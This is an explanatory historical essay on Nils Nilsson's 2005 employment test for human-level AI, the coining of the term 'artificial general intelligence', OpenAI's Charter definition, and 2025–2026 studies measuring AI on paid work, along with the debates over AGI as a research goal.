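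By 2025 engineers had trained robots to fold laundry and to tidy kitchens they had not seen before, often by combining a language model with examples of movements. These robots were slow and made mistakes that a child would not. Much of the training data came from people guiding the mechanical arms through each task, which is expensive. A general-purpose robot is no longer obviously a mirage, but nobody has built one that could take over from a plumber or a hospital cleaner.

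Lighthill treated the failures of robot hands and language programs as evidence for the same conclusion, so he did not consider that machines might master language decades before they could clear a table. Neither did his critics. Turing had come closest to this idea in 1948, when he proposed starting with a brain that had no body.

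## Nilsson's employment test, 2005, and the name "artificial general intelligence"

Lighthill thought AI programs had succeeded only by giving up generality. In the twenty years after his report, most researchers gave it up in their daily work, including many who rejected his conclusions. Nilsson, one of the three inventors of the route-finding method Needham had mentioned, saw this as a detour, and from 1995 he repeatedly urged his colleagues to return to pursuing generality.

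### Narrow programs as tools

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that AI researchers had set out to write programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, then turned to task-specific programs. He thought they were beginning to return to the general aim.

Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, later told the same story as a mountaineering expedition. Newell and Simon, McCarthy, Feigenbaum and others each set up a base camp, and the first pitches were easy. Then critics pointed to the combinatorial explosion and other obstacles ahead, and some climbers decided that it was nobler to help people along the route. The rest improved their equipment, which became so useful that more of them left for the "green valleys" of biology, business and defence. Money was a large part of the reason. Nilsson recalls in his history that, in the slump after the expert systems boom, companies and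 agencies wanted better databases, networks and word processors. AI researchers became content to add bits of intelligence to those.

In 1995 Nilsson expected a return to the goal of general intelligence, mainly because the narrow programs had become an asset. People use calculators, calendars and reference books, and someone with a calculator can be bad at long division. Nilsson wanted "habile" systems, general programs that find out which specialised programs exist for a problem and learn to use them, as a person learns to use a new tool.

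This differs from the "big switch" of the 1970s, in which a designer decides in advance which specialist program handles which problem. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a firm can afford a sixth driver. A big switch fails if nobody has written a specialist for hiring drivers. A habile program could look for the payroll records, work out how to query them, put the figures into a spreadsheet and read the result. It needs general ability to do this, but not skill at arithmetic.

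In *Routes to the Summit*, he added that computers were much faster and cheaper, that researchers were drawing new methods from knowledge of the brain, and that they had solved some very hard problems, such as getting a Volkswagen to drive itself 132 miles through the desert. He still thought human-level AI might take another fifty years or longer.

Nilsson was right about the tools. Chat assistants now search the web, run calculations and write small programs for themselves when a problem calls for it, which is close to what he described. But the return to human-level AI as a goal came later than he expected. Thirteen years after the essay, in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) still complained that few people were working towards it. The slides end with a graph, credited to his old colleague Peter Hart, that marks AI's achievements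 by the age of a person who could match them. The ages fall over time, from 40 for a diagnosing program from around 1970 to 20 for a driverless car of 2005, and then to a ten-year-old child at an unknown date.

### How the test works

Nilsson had been writing about AI and employment since the early 1980s, and in 2005 he made jobs the measure of the goal itself, in an essay called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, a page from a Californian organisation that promotes advanced technology, reprints the central passage. He suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which has three steps:

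1. Take a list of the jobs that people do for pay.
2. For each job, ask whether machines can do it acceptably.
3. Divide the number of jobs that machines can do by the number on the list. The result measures progress towards human-level AI.

Nilsson took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, a website with more than 1,500 kinds of job. He published 22 of them, including paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper, computer programmer, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He later confirmed that he meant every kind of paid work, skilled and unskilled, in and out of offices.

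Turing deliberately kept bodies out of his game, but Nilsson's test includes physical work. Eight of the 22 jobs are mostly manual: cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, engine repairer, machine assembler and packer. A machine that could do everything except use its hands would score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%. Even 64% is generous, because a security guard or a tour guide also has to be somewhere in person.

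The employment test has two advantages over the imitation game. The machine doesn't have to pass as human, so being too good at arithmetic doesn't count against it. And the result is a fraction, the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, so researchers can measure progress well before machines reach human level.

Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people do all of those jobs.

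### A small example

The division involves a hidden choice, though it looks like the easiest step. In this example, a town has only five kinds of job, and a machine can do three of them. The numbers of workers and their pay are invented.

| Job | Workers | Yearly pay | Can the machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | 10 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Paralegal | 40 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Computer programmer | 150 | $100,000 | Yes |
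| Retail salesperson | 500 | $30,000 | No |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 300 | $30,000 | No |

The machine can do 3 of the 5 kinds of job, or 60%, which is the measure Nilsson's wording suggests. Those jobs employ 200 of the 1,000 workers, or 20%, and account for $17.9 million of the $41.9 million in wages, or 43%. All three measures are reasonable, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the share of human work that AI can do".

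Whether the test counts tasks or whole jobs matters even more. A machine that could do 90% of the tasks in each of the five jobs, but could finish none of the jobs without a person, would score 90% by tasks and zero by jobs. Most arguments in 2026 about how near machines are to human-level AI depend on this difference in some form, though the people arguing don't always notice.

Nilsson also left open how to decide whether a machine does a job "acceptably". *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests giving the machine the vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. The post concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. A machine that passed them all would match the human workforce, which is much more than matching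 one person. Anyone who uses the test should say whether "human-level" means matching one person or the whole workforce.

### One system that can be taught

In the abstract of his essay, Nilsson called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a high score reached by writing a program for each job. He proposed starting with a system that has a limited, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, which must include the ability to improve by learning. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the abstract in full.

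If a program for one job takes 100 person-years to write, programs for 1,500 jobs would take 150,000, and they would need revising when the jobs changed, as the maintainers of XCON had found. A system that can learn takes more work to build at first but can then be taught the next job, as a receptionist can retrain as a paralegal.

Nilsson's proposal builds on Turing's child machine, as Nilsson acknowledged, but uses a different final test. He also relied on Minsky, who had written in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable with what it learned from the last. And he liked Brooks's list of four abilities to aim for first: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Language models have since passed the language goal while robots still fall short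 of the dexterity goal, so the order in which children develop these abilities was a poor guide to the order in which machines would.

Nilsson had tried a smaller version of the idea in 1996, when he challenged researchers to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. The people in the building would know what the robot could sense and do, but nothing about its programming, and could ask it for any job within its physical abilities. It had to learn tasks its builders had not foreseen and work for a year without going back to the factory.

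In the employment test, a system would become general first and acquire the separate skills afterwards. Nilsson treated human-level AI as the hardest goal only in the sense that it includes the others, since a system must be able to do every job on the list to get a full score.

### Objections to the employment test

Nilsson recognized that his list of jobs could be out of date by the time machines could do them. Many jobs would disappear, he wrote, as the making of buggy whips had, so the test is whether machines could do a job, even if people still do it. Counting the unemployed instead could badly mismeasure what machines can do, because people might stay in work through comparative advantage, as Simon had expected, even if machines outdid them at everything.

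His answer doesn't quite deal with jobs that people redesign to suit machines. A shop with self-service tills needs fewer cashiers, but no machine there does what a cashier did, because the customers now scan the goods themselves. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, found signs of this on a large scale, using 1,505 expert reports on how far 832 kinds of American job were automated between 1999 and 2019. The 25 most informative features of a job accounted for about 55% of the variation in automation. The link between those features and automation stayed the same for twenty years, while the jobs acquired more of the features that suit machines. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes more generally that a new technology often transforms a whole process, so a machine's ability to do what people did may be a poor guide to how useful it is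 or how many of them it will replace.

The best way to repair the test is to use a list of jobs from a fixed date. A score on the jobs of 2005 would show how machines compare with what people could do in 2005, which is what Nilsson wanted to know, though it would not describe the labour market of 2026.

Another complaint is that Nilsson left out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. But the list is a sample of human abilities, and most unpaid work has a paid equivalent, such as the work of childminders, cooks, cleaners and nurses. The omission would matter more if someone used the score to measure how much human effort machines could save.

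The strongest objection to the test is that a collection of special-purpose systems might pass it together. Nilsson wrote that "AI programs" must be able to perform the jobs, and the scoring would let a company submit 1,500 separate programs. MIRI calls such a collection a "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most, and could not apply what it learned in one area to another. To show how far special-purpose methods can go, MIRI's post cites Google's driverless car. An AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken the car for a general intelligence, but Google had mapped nearly every road beforehand in great detail.

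Nilsson's reply has to come from the other half of his essay, where he calls for one teachable system, and it works only if the test requires such a system. The tester could choose a few jobs after the engineers have finished, as Turing's questioner chose the subjects of conversation. If the tester also allowed the machine only the training that a new employee would get, special-purpose systems would fail at once.

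### A new name for the old aim

By 2005 the people who still wanted a general machine had begun to call it "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, written for a Foresight Institute conference. Gubrud, who was worried about an arms race, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The first known definition of AGI was therefore already about work, eight years before Nilsson's employment test.

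Hardly anybody noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Neither knew of Gubrud's paper until he pointed it out to them afterwards. A workshop took place in Maryland in 2006, and the collection, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. A regular series of conferences began in Memphis in 2008.

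The Dartmouth proposal had stated the same aim fifty years earlier, but a new name was needed, mostly because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean narrow work. The book's preface criticizes the "overwhelming dominance" of narrow AI, and the website of Goertzel's research institute, which Nilsson quotes, says the new term emphasizes the general nature of the abilities its members sought. McCarthy had chosen "artificial intelligence" for much the same reason, but the term no longer served that purpose.

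The name also reflected a disagreement about method. In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel set out what he called the core AGI hypothesis, that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is a different kind of activity from building narrow ones. If that is right, researchers can't expect to reach a general machine by improving specialised programs, and a separate community with its own conferences makes sense. Turing's direct method of 1948 and Simon's forecasts had assumed the opposite. The evidence since then partly favours Goertzel, because the systems that became general were the ones trained on text of every kind. But they came out of ordinary research on translation and language, done largely by people who had never been to an AGI conference.

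The new name lost the rough standard that "human-level" gave for how much a machine must be able to do. Goertzel liked to define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. A machine can have more or less of this ability, so the definition doesn't set a point at which a machine becomes an AGI.

Goertzel and eleven others tried to plan a route to AGI at a workshop in Tennessee in October 2009. Adams and colleagues, who published the result in 2012, thought human intelligence was too varied for any fine-grained measure and adopted Nilsson's goal as the best they could agree on. They also required that new tasks not need reprogramming, a condition missing from Nilsson's test. This rule comes first in their list of requirements, which they adapted from two other researchers, and they added that the system may change its own structure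 but its programmers may not. They gave IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of failure. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it to insurance or a call centre, and Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

Adams and colleagues also left out physical work when they borrowed from Nilsson. His list of jobs had included roofer's helper, but they defined the final goal as the full breadth of "cognitive and intellectual abilities". Many later definitions of AGI also leave out physical work. A machine can be much nearer to one of these two goals than to the other.

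### OpenAI's definition

The phrase spread from a small community to the general public largely because companies adopted it. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses work as the measure, as Gubrud and Nilsson did, but it differs from Nilsson's test in nearly every detail.

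| | Gubrud, 1997 | Nilsson, 2005 | OpenAI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work | Industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | Every kind of paid job | Economically valuable work |
| How well | Well enough to use in place of a person | Acceptably | Better than people |
| How much of it | Nearly any part | A score from 0 to 100% | Most |
| One system or many | Not specified | One teachable system, though the scoring does not require it | "Systems" |

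OpenAI's "outperform" is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably", so a machine that drafts contracts as well as the average paralegal counts for Nilsson but not for OpenAI. OpenAI's "most" is a lower standard, since a machine could meet it while being unable to do nearly half of all valuable work. In the imaginary town of five jobs, a machine that outperformed people at the first three would be an AGI if somebody counted kinds of job, but not if they counted workers or wages.

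Economic value also shifts as machines improve, because whatever they make cheap becomes a smaller part of the economy. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2% are today, mostly because machines took over the work, but combine harvesters aren't considered a step towards AGI. The more work machines do well, the more of the remaining value lies in what they still do badly, so the goal of doing "most economically valuable work" could move further away as they approach it, whereas a fixed list of jobs would stay the same.

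OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project is safety-conscious and comes close to building AGI first. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel would need the kind of counting rule that the Charter leaves out.

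### Trying AI on paid work

Researchers began to measure something close to Nilsson's fraction in 2025. OpenAI's test, GDPval, covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and included only jobs done mainly at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their real work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A task took an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a person's work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and judged which was better or rated them equal.

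The best model in that first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o, from the previous year, did so in about 12%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2.

A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, with very different results. They collected 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, mostly found through the website Upwork. The work included architecture, product design, video editing, games and data analysis. It had taken more than 6,000 hours and was worth over $140,000. AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

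Both studies used models from the same few months, but one figure is about half and the other almost nothing because the tasks differed. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary documents, and the result was usually a text, a spreadsheet or some slides. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects more often needed specialised design software and several kinds of file that had to fit together. The agents handed in broken files, half-finished work and drawings that contradicted one another. A person who wants a job done needs finished, usable work, so the Remote Labor Index is the better guide to what Nilsson had in mind, while GDPval better shows how much a skilled worker could hand over. Neither figure describes the models of December 2026, which are far stronger.

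In the *Fortune* article *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, Bove (2026) reports on data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covering thousands of work tasks. AI's work was judged mostly only "minimally sufficient". That might count as doing the work "acceptably" under Nilsson's test, but it would clearly fail the standard in OpenAI's Charter.

None of these studies gives a score on the employment test. They sample tasks and projects, whereas Nilsson counted whole jobs, and they leave out manual work, which makes up more than a third of his 22 examples.

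### Should AGI be the goal?

In 2025, while companies were racing towards AGI, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* that the field should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. They objected to the goal's effect on research and described six traps, but did not claim that general machines are impossible.

One trap is an illusion of consensus. People who say they are working towards AGI may agree on little, as the table of definitions above shows, even though they seem to share an aim. A vague goal also leads to bad science, because almost any impressive result can pass as progress towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote of a "goal lottery", in which money and circumstance determine the goal far more than its merits do. By "generality debt" they meant that the promise of a machine for everything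 lets people put off deciding what it is for, how to test it and who should be able to use it. The remaining two traps are treating the choice of goal as purely technical, when it involves political and moral values, and shutting out the people and disciplines that might have chosen differently. They recommended setting more goals, making them more specific, and involving more people in choosing them.

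The criticism that AGI is a vague idea is fair for much public talk about it, but weaker against Nilsson's test, whose gaps can be filled in. MIRI also argued in 2013 that people often do useful work before they can precisely define what they are working on. People counted for thousands of years, for example, before anyone had a good definition of number.

A stronger reply comes from the field's recent history. Most researchers pursued specific goals from the 1970s to the 2010s, and many of those goals, including translation, summarising and answering questions, were achieved together when programs learned language in general. The field might have achieved them later if it had dropped the general aim altogether. But early work on the neural networks behind these programs had specific aims, mainly translation, so pluralism deserves some of the credit.

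The point about generality debt is harder to answer. A company that builds a program to read X-rays has at least decided what the program must do, while the makers of general assistants still disagree about how to test them.

Many of their colleagues had similar doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose magazine had printed both of Nilsson's essays, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. It included a survey with 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. When asked about priorities, 77% preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

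The best-known figure from the survey is that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. People often misquote this judgement about a method as a prediction that AGI is far off. The figure is also already dated, because the respondents answered before AI proved major open conjectures in mathematics. Whether those results came from scaling up the approaches of early 2025 is debatable, since developers also changed how they train models to reason. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general direction.

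### Has it already happened?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, that by reasonable standards, including Turing's, AI already had general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

They argued at length that a general intelligence need not be perfect or master every subject, since no person meets either standard, and that it need not work the way a human mind works. Without those demands, they reasoned, the evidence is the same kind people use to judge one another, from conversation, examinations and problems solved across many fields. They then went through ten common objections. They answered the complaint that models make things up by noting that people have false memories too, and the complaint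 that models have no bodies by noting that people do not think someone less intelligent for being unable to move.

They have a good case on their own terms. If "human-level" means matching an ordinary person's range on problems that can be put into words, the best assistants had reached it by then in most subjects and were well past it in many. But an employer applying Nilsson's test would ask about other things, as several critics did.

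One question is whether the machine can learn a job. Nilsson called a machine with this ability "educable" and put the quality at the centre of his proposal. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that people are valuable employees mainly because they learn from their workplace and their mistakes and are better after six months than on the first day, whereas a model starts each session much as it started the last. Assistants that keep notes have partly closed this gap.

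*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how close AI systems are to AGI, which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in thinking tasks. Following a standard theory in psychology, it divides human thinking into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are arbitrary, as is the choice between jobs, workers and wages in Nilsson's test. But the uneven scores are informative, because a person who could form no lasting memories would have great trouble holding down a job, however well they did in exams.

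Chen and his co-authors also answered the economic objection, arguing that a system can be intelligent without making anyone a profit. That is a fair reply to someone who looks for evidence of AGI in the unemployment figures, since firms may take years to reorganise around a new machine. It doesn't meet Nilsson's demand, because he asked only whether machines could do the jobs, regardless of whether anyone had automated them.
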